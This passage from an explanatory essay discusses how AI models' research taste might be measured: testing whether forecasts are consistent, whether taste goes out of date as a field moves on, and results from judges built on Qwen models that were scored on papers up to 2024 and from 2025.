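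But many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models may have benefited from later advances in method, and they had just read summaries of his work. Above all, Hall and Myers compared written designs without carrying them out. A convincing design can fail because the data doesn't exist or the event turns out not to have been random. Still, the same models improved far more at design than at choosing questions, so a good score on one is poor evidence of skill at the other. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which includes choosing the problem, from tactical taste, which includes designing experiments and interpreting results, and lists the relation between the two as an open question.

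### Revising beliefs afterwards

Once the result arrives, the researcher has to decide how much to change their mind. Probability theory sets a limit on how they can plan to do this, because current confidence has to equal the average of the confidence they expect to have later:

confidence now = chance of success × confidence after success + chance of failure × confidence after failure

Suppose a forecaster gives a method a 60% chance of helping a large model. It would raise this to 80% if a small pilot run succeeded and lower it to 30% if the pilot failed. These forecasts are consistent only if it also gives the pilot a 60% chance of success. If it gives the pilot a 90% chance, the weighted average of 80% and 30% is 75%, not 60%, so at least one of its numbers must be wrong.

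Examiners could check a forecaster's consistency without running any experiments, but a consistent forecaster can still learn the wrong lesson from a result. A better test would use real sequences of experiments, like those in TasteVal's forecasting test, where the forecaster reads the earlier results from the same run. Examiners could hide the latest result, ask for a forecast of the next experiment, then reveal the hidden result and ask again. If the second forecasts are no more accurate on average than the first, the forecaster isn't learning from the revealed results.

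It would be harder to test how a researcher deals with a result that fits none of their explanations. The result might come from a bug, chance or something new. Forecasting tests specify in advance which number to predict, so they give no credit for noticing that a different number looks odd. One could hide known bugs in the records of past experiments and see whether a forecaster finds them, but that test would cover only the surprises its designers had thought of.

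### Does taste go out of date?

The idea that taste is a stock of experience, which loses value as the field moves on, can be written in its simplest form as:

change in taste per year = experience gained − share lost × current taste

Someone who gains 10 units of taste a year and loses a fifth of their total each year levels off at 50 units. If the field moves twice as fast and they lose two fifths a year, they level off at 25, unless they also see twice as many experiments. This matters for takeoff models because AI that speeds up research would also make existing taste go out of date faster. A laboratory that ran ten times as many experiments might have no better taste than before if its knowledge also went out of date ten times as fast.

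People usually reply that models can learn from records. Every copy of a model can read about all of a laboratory's experiments, while one person sees only a small share of them. Claude Opus 5's forecasts improved a good deal when it had records of past experiments. For standards that experts can't fully put into words, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes training models on the traces that institutions leave when they apply those standards. However, a record may omit much of what a researcher learned by doing the work, and records of old methods go out of date.

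Tong and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The team trained its judges on papers published through 2024, then tested them on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The table shows some of the judges, each labeled with the Alibaba model it started from.

| Starting model | Accuracy on papers up to 2024 | Accuracy on papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.9% | 72.5% |
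| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 82.7% | 83.1% |

The three Qwen2.5 judges lost between 7 and 8 percentage points on the 2025 pairs, while the two Qwen3 judges lost nothing. Harder pairs alone can't explain this, because all five judges would then have done worse. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025, so the newer models may have known more about recent research. That would fit the view that taste has to be kept up to date.

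Memorization could also explain the pattern. Qwen2.5 may have learned during its original training which older papers became famous, and Qwen3 may have been trained on some of the 2025 papers. But the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better on the 2025 papers, though it was weak on both sets.

A forecasting test could measure the loss more cleanly. Each month, researchers could test an unchanged model on experiments that finished after its knowledge cut-off, and give the same test to a copy that reads the latest records. If the tests stayed equally difficult, the decline in the unchanged model's accuracy would show how fast its taste was going out of date, and the difference in accuracy between the two models would show how much of the loss the records can make up for.
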